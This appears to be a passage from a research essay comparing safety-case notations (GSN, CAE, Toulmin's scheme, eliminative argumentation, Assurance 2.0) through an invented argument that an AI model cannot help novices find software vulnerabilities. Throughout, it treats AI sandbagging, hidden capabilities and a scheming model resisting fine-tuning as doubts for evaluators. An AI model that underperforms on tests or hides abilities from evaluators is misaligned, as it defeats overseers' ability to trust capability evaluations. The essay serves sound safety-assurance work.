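The assumption that the risk models are complete would go higher up, on the strategy that divides cyber risk into separate routes. GSN can therefore record all six assumptions but doesn't require any of them.

Under GSN's rules, nothing in the diagram can support an assumption. If the evaluators have an audit of their elicitation, they have to turn A2 into a goal and put the audit underneath as a solution. This convention is useful because an oval then means that the diagram contains no evidence for the statement. But there may be evidence elsewhere. Adelard notes that an assumption can also mark a claim that another party deals with, so a developer might assume that the list of risk models is complete because a government agency maintains it. A reader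 can't tell from the oval alone whether the agency or anyone else has evidence for the claim.

The notation also does not limit how much a writer may assume. SCSC's own introduction to it gives "All credible hazards have been identified" as its example of an assumption. The completeness of the risk models is the same kind of claim, and it is among the hardest to establish for an AI system.

A carelessly worded strategy node can hide an assumption. In "Argument by comparison on representative tasks", the word "representative" contains all of A1, though the phrase appears only to describe the method. SCSC warns against putting part of the argument in a strategy, because the goals underneath can't properly support a claim made there, and the claim goes unacknowledged.

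J1 has a different weakness. It supports the threshold of 16 by citing a panel's recommendation, much as the standard's example of a justification cites a domain safety standard that permits the writer's approach. If the panel misjudged how much skill a real attack takes, J1 is still true but G1 may be false. To show that 16 is the right threshold, the argument needs a goal that claims this, with evidence under it.

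### How a context node can narrow a claim

The definition in C1 removes an assumption from the argument. If "the model" means the March version with the tools it had then, G1 doesn't cover what happens when someone fine-tunes the model in June, so G1 is easier to support. This causes a problem if the top goal is that the model poses no unacceptable risk during a year of use, because "the model" there means a product that people will modify, and G1 covers only a fixed version.

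SCSC illustrates this slippage with the word "software", which may mean all of a system's software in one goal and only the application software further down. The standard also has a procedure for joining arguments from separate modules. In its example, a goal requires a property to hold seven days a week but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday, so the join is invalid however good the weekday evidence is. Someone has to compare the two contexts to notice this. In the hacking argument, the mismatch is between a date in one node and a period of use in another, perhaps several pages apart.

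The different readings of context nodes date from the early definitions. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, one of the first specifications of GSN, introduced context as a way to show how an argument depends on information from elsewhere. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (Graydon, 2014) quotes the thesis at length and finds that Kelly never quite settles how context affects whether an argument is sound. Kelly discusses Toulmin's scheme as background but doesn't use it to explain context.

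Suppose a goal about hacking tests has the context "Vulnerability-discovery suite, Appendix A". Graydon's three readings would then be:

- The suite that the evaluators ran matches the description in Appendix A. This is a claim, and it could be false.
- The goal is about this suite and no other. This only identifies the subject, so it is neither true nor false.
- The reader can find details in Appendix A. The effect on the argument is then unclear, because the reader might use anything in the appendix.

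In a discussion with Graydon, Kelly suggested that the nodes below inherit the understanding that the context creates, and not the contextual information itself.

Another method, assured safety arguments, gives context a much larger role. According to Graydon, attaching a context document in this method amounts to claiming that the document is the kind of thing its name implies and that it has every property the argument below it needs. His example is the safety argument for an insulin pump, with a list of credible hazards as context. The argument deals with five hazards, from low blood sugar to allergic reactions, and is valid only if the list is complete and correct, a condition that no node in the diagram states.

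This matters for the list of risk models. A writer may put "Argument over all identified risk models" in a strategy and attach the list as context. To a reader who follows the assured method, this implies that the list is complete, but to another reader it only identifies the list the writer used, and "all identified risk models" is satisfied even if the developer identified only two. The guidance in SCSC's standard uses the same wording in an example about an industrial press. The strategy covers "all identified operating hazards", and the diagram lists three ways the machine could trap an operator, but no assumption states that there are no others. The text does add that writers should record any significant assumptions.

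GSN has an optional extension that can fix much of this. A writer can put a small black square, called an assurance claim point, on a line or a solution to refer to a separate argument for trusting that step or document. A square on the line below G1 could point to the evidence that the tasks are representative and the elicitation adequate. Each square should have a corresponding argument, but the writer decides whether to add a square.

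The standard's advice to reviewers exposes the missing assumptions better than its rules for drawing diagrams do. It suggests checking coverage, which would lead a reviewer to ask whether the risk models are complete. Under relevance, it gives the example of using tests of an earlier software version to support a claim about a later one, which is close to the problem of later fine-tuning. Under robustness, it distinguishes between barely meeting a requirement and exceeding it by a margin. Reviewers could apply this advice to a diagram in any notation or to the prose paragraph.

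### The inference in CAE

With the building blocks for CAE, the inference needs fewer nodes:

- Claim C1: The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities.
  - Argument: substitution of a test result for a real-world ability.
    - Side-claim W1: A model that could do this would solve at least 16 of the 40 tasks under the test conditions.
    - Claim C2: The model solved 9 of the 40 tasks under the test conditions.
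      - Evidence E1: Evaluation report, section 4.

C1 follows from C2 and W1, so the only doubt about this step is whether W1 is true. The GSN diagram lists only the three assumptions its writer thought of, whereas W1 must be strong enough for C1 to follow from C2. Anyone can test W1 by looking for a counterexample, a model that would solve fewer than 16 tasks and still bring a non-expert up to apprentice level.

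The search reveals a gap in the six assumptions. The conclusion is about a person using the model, but the score measures the model working alone. If the model had solved 13 tasks and a non-expert could solve 4 others, the two together would solve 17, more than the apprentices, though neither gets near 16 alone. Even with the model's actual score of 9, a person and a model might solve tasks together that neither could solve alone. In the hacking template, the side-claim about the choice of evaluation setups covers this point. The GSN version has no node for it, and its row of ovals doesn't show that one is missing.

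W1 covers four of the assumptions at once, and a careful writer would split it up:

1. A model that could raise a non-expert to apprentice level would have the abilities that the tasks test.
2. It would have them to a degree that corresponds to a score of 16 or more.
3. The evaluators made enough effort to bring those abilities out.
4. The model was not hiding them.

Side-claims are claims, so each of these can have its own supporting evidence, which is their main practical advantage over assumptions in GSN. Another side-claim, attached to the decomposition above C1, is that the risk models are complete.

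Whether the argument has to address later tools and fine-tuning depends on the wording of C1. If C1 includes the words "for the next year", W1 as written is too weak, because it describes a test of the model as it is now. The writer then has to add a side-claim about how much people could improve the model in a year, or lower the threshold to leave a margin. If C1 gives no period, the writer can meet the method's requirements without mentioning later tools or fine-tuning.

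*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives the blocks from an empirical analysis of real cases, with the aim of standardising and simplifying how people write them. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues) describes the blocks as a restrictive set of common argument fragments that also separates the inductive parts of an argument from the deductive ones. The restriction helps because a writer who has to call the step a substitution is more likely to ask what makes the substitute a good one. But the cases behind the blocks date from 2014 or earlier, and an engineer who learned substitution on reactor shutdown systems has no particular reason to think of sandbagging, since those systems do not deliberately fail tests.

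The side-claim can also be unsupported, vacuous or missing. A memory aid for Assurance 2.0, which Rushby (2024) co-wrote, describes an argument node as having a parent claim, one or more sub-claims and "usually a side-claim". It also lets writers mark a claim as an assumption, so W1 could stand with no support, like three of the side-claims in the hacking template. A writer could also use "The test is adequate" as the side-claim, but "adequate" means little more than that the step works, and a reviewer could not say what would count against it. In the simpler form of CAE, where the argument node is optional, C1 can rest directly on C2 with no side-claim, which is about as uninformative as the two-node GSN diagram.

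### The inference in Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958 because he thought formal logic was a poor guide to how people assess arguments in practice. He pictured an argument as the defence of a claim against a challenger, an exchange that Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on the scheme. The challenger asks what the person making the claim has to go on, and the answer is the data. The challenger then asks how the data lead to the claim, and the answer is the warrant, a rule that data of this kind entitle people to draw conclusions of that kind. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the person gives its backing. A qualifier, such as "probably" or "presumably", indicates how much force the warrant gives the claim. The rebuttal consists of circumstances in which the warrant would not apply.

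The hacking inference then becomes:

- Data: The model solved 9 of the 40 tasks, and apprentices solved 16 on average.
- Qualifier: Presumably.
- Claim: The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities.
- Warrant: If a model scores below the apprentice baseline on this suite, one may conclude that it cannot raise a non-expert to that level.
- Backing: In experiments, scores on the suite predicted how well people found vulnerabilities in real software.
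- Rebuttal: Unless the elicitation was inadequate, the model sandbagged, or someone later gives it better tools or fine-tuning.

The warrant relies on the tasks and the threshold, and the backing gives the reasons to trust both. The writer could put elicitation in the rebuttal, as here, or defend it in a preliminary argument about the data. Sandbagging fits particularly well in the rebuttal because the writer can say that the conclusion doesn't hold if the model was dishonest, without having to assert that it was honest, which may be impossible to show. Later notations represent such doubts as separate nodes.

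This layout covers one step from data to claim, so it has no place for the completeness of the risk models. Spinuzzi points out that the scheme is recursive, since anyone can treat one of its statements as a claim and give it its own argument. A writer could therefore build a second argument, from the results on each risk model to overall safety, with completeness in its warrant. But a safety case with fifty steps would need fifty of these layouts, and GSN and CAE are much more convenient for showing how the steps connect.

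In Toulmin's account, standards for good backing vary by field. Backing may be a statute, a biological classification system or census figures. Critics object that this puts a field's specialists beyond outside criticism, because they set their own standards. Hitchcock and Verheij count four attempts in their volume to rescue the scheme from this kind of relativism. The objection has some practical force for AI evaluations because the field is young, its standards of backing are unsettled, and some of the specialists settling them work for the companies whose models are being tested.

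Philosophers also disagree about what a warrant is, and the difference affects what a reviewer can check. Hitchcock and Verheij report that Lilian Bermejo-Luque reads a warrant as a statement about the particular case. Here, the warrant would be that the model did not both score 9 and have the ability to raise a non-expert to apprentice level. Since the model did score 9, this statement is true exactly when the conclusion is true, so a reviewer could not confirm it without already knowing whether the model has that ability.

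James Freeman reads a warrant as a general rule that would also hold in cases that haven't come up, so it would cover any model that scores below the baseline under normal conditions. His reading is more useful for a safety case because people can test the rule on other models. They could give non-experts several models that score below the baseline and see whether any of the non-experts reach apprentice level on real software. If some do, that counts against the warrant, whatever is true of the model in the safety case.

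### The qualifier

The basic tree notations have no equivalent of the qualifier "presumably". Under SCSC's standard, only the probable truth of the premises passes to the conclusion, but the lines in a diagram don't show how probable it is. In Toulmin's scheme, a writer might use "very probably" for a score of 9 and a much weaker qualifier for a score of 15.

A writer can put "probably" into the text of a GSN goal or a CAE claim, but the word then becomes part of the claim. The goal or claim above it also needs a "probably", or else an uncertain claim supports a certain one. Putting a number in the claim doesn't solve this either. The memory aid for Assurance 2.0 allows a claim to state a probability, for example that a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. That probability describes how the system behaves, and someone could be very sure or quite unsure that the claim is true.

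According to Hitchcock and Verheij, Toulmin took a person who says "probably" to be committing himself guardedly to the statement. A decision-maker can learn from such a qualifier that the author has reservations, but not how large they are. The words also come without a rule for combining them, so if a safety case contains eight steps and each conclusion is "presumably" true, nobody can work out from the words alone how far to trust the last one.

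### Where each notation puts the assumptions

In the table, "required" means that the step is incomplete unless something covers the assumption. The writer may still combine several assumptions in one sentence or leave that sentence unsupported.

| Assumption | Prose | GSN | CAE with side-claims | Toulmin's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the real activity | Allowed | Allowed, as an assumption or a goal | Required, within the side-claim | Required, within the warrant |
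| The threshold is right | Allowed | Allowed, as an assumption or a goal; a justification gives only the reason for choosing it | Required, within the side-claim | Required, within the warrant |
| Elicitation was adequate | Allowed | Allowed, as an assumption or a goal | Required, within the side-claim | Allowed, in the rebuttal or a separate argument |
| The model did not sandbag | Allowed | Allowed, as an assumption or a goal | Required, within the side-claim | Allowed, in the rebuttal |
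| The list of risk models is complete | Allowed | Allowed, one level up | Required, one level up | No place in this argument |
| The result holds after later changes | Allowed | Allowed, or a context node can exclude later changes | Required if the claim covers later use | Allowed, in the rebuttal |

CAE with side-claims handles this inference best, though by a smaller margin than the table suggests. A GSN writer who turns A1, A2 and A3 into goals and supports each one has a better argument than a CAE writer whose side-claim is just that the test is adequate. The advantage of the side-claim is that someone who knows the CAE building blocks will notice when a substitution lacks one, whereas a GSN strategy without assumptions looks normal.

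### Templates and patterns

Most developers won't start from scratch. They can copy the hacking template or use a library such as the one Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Lee, Zhu and colleagues define a template as a blueprint for the safety case of a particular kind of system, and a pattern as a smaller, reusable fragment of argument. Their four patterns cover discovering a system's abilities through evaluation, judging added risk when there is no ground truth, keeping a case current as the system changes, and accepting risk on the basis of thresholds. Their example is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

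Lee and colleagues also classify claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and they list five types of argument and seven families of evidence. In their terms, the hacking inference is probably a capability-based claim with a comparative argument and empirical evidence. Shared labels are somewhat useful because, as Lee and colleagues point out, two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". But the labels don't show whether the inference is good. The paper's introduction to CAE defines claims, arguments and evidence but doesn't mention side-claims, so a writer could classify all three parts correctly and still leave out W1.

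Two of the problems that Lee and colleagues describe are relevant to the six assumptions. First, many arguments about AI show only that a system is no worse than some baseline, often one that nobody has formally certified, which weakens the deductive part of the argument. The apprentices' score of 16 is a baseline of this kind. Second, companies build products on models owned by others, who may update them without notice, so the version a company tested may not be the version its customers use.

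Reusing an argument can carry its assumptions over unexamined, as a template in SCSC's GSN standard shows. The template is for arguing that a piece of software is acceptably safe. It has blanks for the system, the software, the hazards and the ways the software might contribute to each hazard, and a table supplies the entries. In the worked example, the software controls the fuel supply to an engine. The template also includes the assumption "All system hazards have been correctly identified", which has no blank and so appears word for word in the finished argument. The standard allows fixed elements to recur in this way as long as the copies are identical.

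The same thing could happen with the hacking inference. Suppose a developer reuses the GSN version for next year's model and changes the date, the tools and the score. G2 is now about the new model, and Sn1 refers to a new report. The developer leaves A1, A2 and A3 unchanged because their wording still fits. But the new model may be far better at recognising a test, so A3, which was probably true for the old model, may now be false. The threshold may also be out of date if apprentices have new tools. A developer who copies the full hacking template also inherits its 2024 judgement about sandbagging and three side-claims that have no evidence.

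All this is inferred from how templates work, not from observing how engineers use them. Copying a template can also help. A developer starting from nothing might never think of sandbagging or of choosing between evaluation setups, and the hacking template has a box for each. An inexperienced team may well be better off with a template, even if it copies the author's omissions along with these useful prompts.

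SCSC tries to limit the risk by asking anyone who publishes a pattern to describe when it applies, what it assumes, and what work remains for the user, including any assumptions that still need support. This helps if the user reads the description. Putting blanks in the assumptions themselves would be a stronger safeguard. A3 could read "The evaluators checked {model} for sandbagging by {method} on {date}". GSN already uses a small triangle to mark a node with unfilled blanks, and writers must fill in or remove all such nodes before they deliver the argument, or supply a table with the missing entries. The developer would then have to name a method and a date, and a reviewer could ask for records of the check, though a completed check still wouldn't prove that the model was not sandbagging.

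Automation could make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues envisage a software tool that updates the safety case whenever developers change or retest the system. If a new version of the model solves 11 tasks, the tool could replace the 9 in C2 within minutes. But W1 would still rest on experiments with the old version, unless someone had decided in advance which changes to a model require people to review the side-claim.

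## Notations that record doubts and check the logic

A side-claim shows reviewers what to challenge, but CAE doesn't require anyone to challenge it. Some safety engineers therefore put objections in the argument, next to the claims they threaten, so that readers can see which objections are still unanswered. The eight defeaters in the hacking template are objections of this kind, and several methods also give such objections formal consequences.

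### Three kinds of defeater

There are only three kinds of defeater, according to Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). In the invented hacking test, where the model solved 9 tasks and apprentices solved 16, they might look like this:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim. For example, a data analyst with no security training uses the model and finds as many weaknesses in real software as an apprentice would.
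- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the grading program rejected correct answers, so the model really solved more than 9 tasks.
- An undercutting defeater describes circumstances in which the conclusion is doubtful even though the premises are true. For example, the model did solve only 9 tasks, but it was sandbagging.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses only two kinds of defeaters, rebutting and undercutting, and the undercutting kind seems to also cover doubts about evidence.

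Most serious doubts about a low score are undercutting. None of the six assumptions behind the hacking inference is about whether the evaluators counted correctly. If the tasks are unrepresentative or the elicitation was poor, 9 is still the right count, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Undermining defeaters are usually easier to deal with, since evaluators can repair the grading program and rerun the test.

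Whether a doubt counts as undercutting or rebutting also depends on how the writer has set out the argument. If the argument goes directly from the model's score to its inability, discovering that the model was sandbagging undercuts that step. If the writer has added the side-claim that the model was not hiding its abilities, the same discovery rebuts that side-claim.

### Eliminative argumentation

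In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply this idea to engineering. In their method, later called eliminative argumentation, a claim has support only to the extent that people have removed reasons to doubt it. A successful test counts as support only once someone can say which doubt it removes.

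Goodenough and colleagues work through the example of a keypad on a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is logs that show no user errors. They write out the rule behind the inference (if nobody saw any errors, the markings are unambiguous) and look for ways the rule could fail. There may have been too few trials, or the users or the conditions of use may have been unusual. The logs may also be inaccurate, which is a doubt about the evidence rather than the rule.

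This is very close to an inability argument, since the evidence in both is that something did not happen. Almost the same doubts about the rule apply here. The model may have had too few attempts at each task, the evaluators may be unlike real attackers, and the test conditions may be unlike real ones.

Goodenough and colleagues find six specific doubts about the keypad markings and consider four of them eliminated, so their confidence is 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". It isn't a fraction, and it has little to do with the probability that the claim is true.

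The count favours teams that don't look very hard for doubts. A team that thinks of two doubts and removes both reaches 2|2, or total confidence, while a team that thinks of ten and removes eight reaches only 8|10, even though it probably knows much more about its model. People can also pad the list with weak doubts that are easy to remove. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording, for every defeater, why someone raised or dismissed it, what that judgement assumes, and how much the doubt could damage the argument.

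Goodenough and colleagues themselves say that the total is less interesting than the remaining doubts. For the hacking test, those might be that nobody has compared the tasks with vulnerabilities in real software and that nobody has fine-tuned the model. An executive can act on that list but not on 4|6 alone.

Removing every listed doubt supports the claim only if the list is complete. The keypad argument therefore includes another undercutting defeater, which is that the engineers may not have identified all the relevant design errors. An eliminative argument about hacking would need the same kind of defeater, because its list of risk models may also be incomplete.

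The software company BlackBerry QNX combined this method with GSN. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes engineers recording all their doubts and arguing that their own system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for one's existing view, works in favour of safety. The company is describing its own practice, so this is weak evidence that the method works. But arguing for the opposite conclusion ought to suit inability arguments particularly well, because someone trying to show that a model can help attackers has good reason to write better prompts and try better tools, which good elicitation requires.

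### Challenges in GSN

GSN gained symbols for objections in 2021. A dashed arrow with an open head represents a challenge and can run from a goal or a solution to any node or line in the diagram. If the challenge succeeds, the writer draws a cross over its target. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) presents this "dialectic" notation as a way to record counter-arguments and counter-evidence and the response to them. It refers to criticisms of bias in safety cases made by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft.

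The ability to challenge a line is particularly useful for inability arguments. Suppose a writer links the claim "the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level" directly to the evaluation report and states no assumptions. A reviewer who suspects sandbagging can still challenge the line between them. The evaluators can then challenge her objection, for instance with evidence that fine-tuning didn't raise the score.

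Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that the GSN standard leaves experts to judge how a defeated goal affects the rest of the argument. The standard also lets practitioners decide whether to keep challenges in the final diagram, so a developer could remove an awkward one before publication and still comply.

### Assurance 2.0

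Assurance 2.0 is stricter. Its goal, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), is "indefeasible confidence", which means being sure that no credible new information would change the decision. Barrett and colleagues describe three stages. First, the developer builds a positive case, in which evidence supports the top claim through steps that are as deductive as possible. Second, people build a negative case by searching for defeaters and trying to resolve them. Third, the developer records the remaining doubts and judges whether their risk is acceptable.

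Claims in this method can be true, false or unsupported. When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, become unsupported before anyone has investigated. The developer can restore the claim by refuting the defeater or changing the argument. The developer can also accept the doubt as a residual risk, but must justify doing so. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof for each objection as well as for the whole case.

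Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate these rules with an electrician who has installed a new light. The positive case is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, with a side-claim that there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer objects that any of the three might work now but fail soon. The electrician answers part of this by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has checked whether the switch and the wiring will last, so the claim that the light is OK remains unsupported. "OK" only meant "OK now", and the remedy is to rewrite the claim to cover both the present and the future, and argue for each. The word "cannot" in the hacking argument has the same ambiguity, which an objection about next year's tools would expose.

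A bad test result doesn't automatically make an inability claim false. Suppose the model solves 20 tasks. The sub-claim that it scored below 16 is then false, but the model could still be useless to a real attacker, because the practice tasks may be easier than the attack. Concluding that the model is dangerous merely because one argument for its safety has failed would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Under the ordinary rule, the inability claim therefore becomes unsupported, but not false. It becomes false only if evidence counts strongly against it, such as a trial in which non-experts with the model match apprentices on real software. In 2024 the software for Assurance 2.0 could not yet handle this kind of refutation.

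The two methods seem to treat answered objections differently. In eliminative argumentation, removing a doubt adds support, whereas in Assurance 2.0, refuting a defeater leaves the case with the same logical status as if nobody had raised it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. The answer probably depends on how likely the objection was to succeed. If a serious attempt to expose sandbagging fails, that is evidence about the model, whereas refuting a far-fetched objection provides very little.

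A more practical weakness is that the software treats each argument step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. It also treats designated assumptions as true, and at the lowest level it checks only that evidence is present, not whether it is any good. If a developer designates the side-claim of the hacking inference as an assumption and attaches the evaluation report, the software evaluates the inability claim as true. A case that nobody has reviewed therefore looks the same as one in which reviewers found nothing wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this default to having reviewers tick off each step, because a defeater can record the reason for an objection. But a developer could easily have reviewers tick off each step and also record their objections as defeaters.

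### The logic of a side-claim

With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", a step in Assurance 2.0 should have this form:

(S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ∧ W) → C

The S's are sub-claims, W is the side-claim and C is the conclusion. Two rules of inference are enough to reach C. Conjunction introduction derives A ∧ B from A and B, and modus ponens derives B from A and A → B. The writer establishes each sub-claim and W, joins them by conjunction introduction, and then uses modus ponens with the if-then statement to derive C.

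Barrett and colleagues show what W contributes in their expanded version of the template's argument about novel attacks:

- C: The developer detects a new type of attack and takes the AI system offline within seven days.
- S₁: Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- S₂: The developer revises the safety case within its time limit.
- S₃: The developer takes the system offline within one day.
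- W: These activities follow one another without delay.

For the three limits to add up to seven days, S₂ can allow five. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times for the activities and g₁ and g₂ are the gaps between them, the total is

t₁ + g₁ + t₂ + g₂ + t₃ ≤ 1 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 1 = 7

The sub-claims limit the t's, and W sets the g's to zero. Without W, an alert could sit unread over a weekend, making g₁ two days. All three sub-claims would still be true, but the whole process could take nine days. S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ therefore does not entail C.

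With W included, the if-then statement is simple addition, and anyone who doubts C has to doubt W or one of the sub-claims. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to the evidence for S₁ and think it quite likely to succeed, because attackers sometimes exploit weaknesses for a long time without anyone noticing. Another defeater is that the company might not follow its emergency protocol under pressure.

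The wording of S₃ also has a problem that no check of the argument's form would catch. In the original, the system goes offline within a day of the top-level safety claim "becoming false". Read literally, that means within a day of the risk becoming unacceptable, even if nobody has noticed, so S₃ would guarantee a quick shutdown without S₁ or S₂. Barrett and colleagues presumably mean within a day of the developer finding out.

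### From a test score to inability

The CAE version of the hacking inference has the same structure, with a single sub-claim. The sub-claim S is that the model solved 9 of 40 tasks. The side-claim W is that a model able to raise a non-expert to apprentice level would solve at least 16. The conclusion C is that this model cannot raise a non-expert to that level.

If C were false, the model could raise a non-expert to apprentice level, and by W it would have solved at least 16 tasks. It solved 9 (S), so C is true. The argument takes the form of modus ponens if W is restated as its contrapositive, that a model that solves fewer than 16 tasks cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level. In symbols, the argument is (S ∧ W) → C.

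S alone does not entail C. If a capable model sandbags, or if its evaluators wrote poor prompts, S is true and C is false. W rules out both possibilities, which makes the step from S to C valid. But anyone who worried about sandbagging before will now worry just as much about whether W is true, so adding W moves the doubt from the inference into a premise without reducing it.

Splitting W into separate claims about the tasks, the threshold, elicitation and sandbagging moves the doubt again, this time into claims that different experts can examine. A statistician may be able to assess the threshold, and a fine-tuning specialist may be able to assess elicitation. The benefit comes from making the doubts easier to investigate, not from the argument's validity.

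Validity alone gives little assurance, because a writer can make any step valid by choosing "if S, then C" as the side-claim. For example, "The company's offices have blue carpets, and if they have blue carpets, the model is harmless" is a valid argument that the model is harmless.

The two examples also differ in how directly a developer can test W. The developer can hold a drill and check the timestamps for delays between detection and shutdown. The side-claim of the hacking inference is about how a model would have scored if it had an ability it may lack. The developer can test other models known to have the ability, but must then also assume that this model would behave like them.

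### Whether formal checking helps

A logically valid argument can still be a bad one. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalising safety arguments improves them, or improves them enough to be worthwhile. It could also limit the audience to people who can read formal logic. For an AI model, that could exclude most of the board members and officials who have to make the decision.

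In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three industrial safety cases and found fallacies often enough to matter. This is a good reason to check arguments, but not yet a reason to check them formally, because many fallacies are valid in form. Formal checks would be more attractive if the typical mistake in a safety case were a mistake in its form.

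Barrett and colleagues give AI examples of two fallacies, circular reasoning and equivocation. In the first, a developer cites an evaluation whose designers assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability in question. In the second, "uplift" has a more demanding meaning near the top of the argument than further down. If the same sentence appears in both places, the software treats it as the same claim despite the difference in meaning.

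Even a formal proof is open to the usual doubts about claims, evidence and inferences, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) examines those doubts by placing a proof inside an eliminative argument. An inability argument contains nothing as certain as a proof, so a larger share of its problems will be in its premises.

In their account of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish validity, which depends only on how the claims fit together, from soundness, which also requires the premises to be believable. Software checks validity, while people judge soundness. The claims stay in ordinary English and the logic connecting them is very simple, so readers don't need training in formal logic. Checking the logic also adds little work, because the drawing tool prevents many errors of form as the writer builds the argument. When a reviewer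 doubts a premise, she records the doubt as a defeater, which makes the claim unsupported, and the software shows how far up the argument the loss of support extends.

This answers the worry about the audience and most of the worry about cost. It does less to show that the arguments get better. The benefit seems to come almost entirely from the writer's effort to find a side-claim strong enough to close the gap. A writer could make the same effort in prose, though Assurance 2.0 makes it harder to skip. An experiment could measure the difference by giving two groups of reviewers the same hacking argument with a flaw planted in the elicitation, one version with side-claims and one without, and comparing how often each group finds the flaw.

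### Who looks for doubts, and when they stop

A safety case's authors know it best, but they also want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest searching for doubts in stages. The case's authors first attack their own argument, perhaps by supposing that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the case then attack it, followed by outsiders such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers. The case is revised after each round. As an example of what outsiders can find, Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

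They compare this to a court, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. The comparison works only if the two sides are somewhat equal. A prosecutor can demand documents and call witnesses, while an outside reviewer may have two weeks with a chat window and no way to fine-tune the model. She could raise the doubt that the evaluators under-elicited the model but could not investigate it. This hurts the developer under Assurance 2.0, because an uninvestigated defeater blocks the top claim, but it may have no effect under GSN.

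Language models may be able to help find doubts about a safety case, an idea that *CoDefeater* (2024) explores in two case studies. A developer should probably not use the model under evaluation for this, since a model that would sandbag on a hacking test might also fail to tell reviewers that sandbagging is possible.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can always think of another doubt, and say that many find this disturbing when they first meet the method. They stop looking for doubts when a claim seems so obvious that no further doubt is credible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a stricter marker, "Is OK", for an inference whose premise and conclusion are logically equivalent, a standard that few steps in an inability argument could meet.

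In Assurance 2.0, a case is closed when every claim has support and the developer has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. This rule covers only the doubts that people have found. In the hacking template, for example, the response to the doubt about sandbagging is to fine-tune the model, and the next doubt is that a scheming model might resist the training. If nobody had raised that second doubt, the branch would have closed one step earlier, even though the model might still resist the training.

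A developer could roughly estimate how many doubts are missing by having two groups search for them independently. Suppose each group finds ten doubts. If nine are on both lists, there are probably about 11 in total (10 × 10 ÷ 9), and the search is nearly finished. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 50. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to overlook the same doubts, which is likely when everyone comes from the same small field.

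Some doubts will remain after any search. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them into doubts about whether a step is really deductive, doubts about evidence, and doubts about steps that are valid but not sound in their setting. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubts, which come from outside the developer's control. Doubts about later tools and fine-tuning by users would belong in this category.

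### The six assumptions in six notations

This table adds two columns to the earlier one. "Allowed" still means the writer may leave the assumption out, and "required" still means the step is incomplete unless something covers the assumption. "Prompted" means looking for doubts of this kind is part of the method, but the argument will look complete even if nobody thinks of this particular doubt. GSN's column is the same as before, because its challenges are optional.

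Assurance 2.0 has the best entries because it combines CAE's side-claims with a search for doubts. It also takes the most work, and a developer can still defeat its purpose by writing a vague side-claim and searching half-heartedly for doubts.

| Assumption | Prose | GSN | CAE with side-claims | Toulmin's scheme | Eliminative argumentation | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the real activity | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Required | Prompted | Required and prompted |
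| The threshold is right | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Required | Prompted | Required and prompted |
| Elicitation was adequate | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Allowed | Prompted | Required and prompted |
| The model did not sandbag | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Allowed | Prompted | Required and prompted |
| The list of risk models is complete | Allowed | Allowed, one level up | Required, one level up | No place in this argument | Prompted, one level up | Required and prompted, one level up |
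| The result holds after later changes | Allowed | Allowed | Required if the claim covers later use | Allowed | Prompted | Required if the claim covers later use, and prompted in any case |

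## Calculating confidence in the conclusion

Assurance 2.0 classes a claim as true, false or unsupported, which doesn't distinguish a claim that reviewers barely accepted from one that nobody doubts. Some researchers therefore give each claim a probability, called its confidence, and use these probabilities to calculate confidence in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of the hacking template. They compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If 1 in 20 of her predictions of sun has been wrong, she can have 95% confidence in the next one. A developer who argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability has no long record of such arguments to draw on, so most of the probabilities have to come from judgement.

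### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Suppose a conclusion depends on two claims, and reviewers have 90% confidence in each. The product rule multiplies the two figures, which gives 81%. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the two 10% doubts and subtracts them from 100%, which gives 80%. For a conclusion C with sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W, the rules are:

Product: P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

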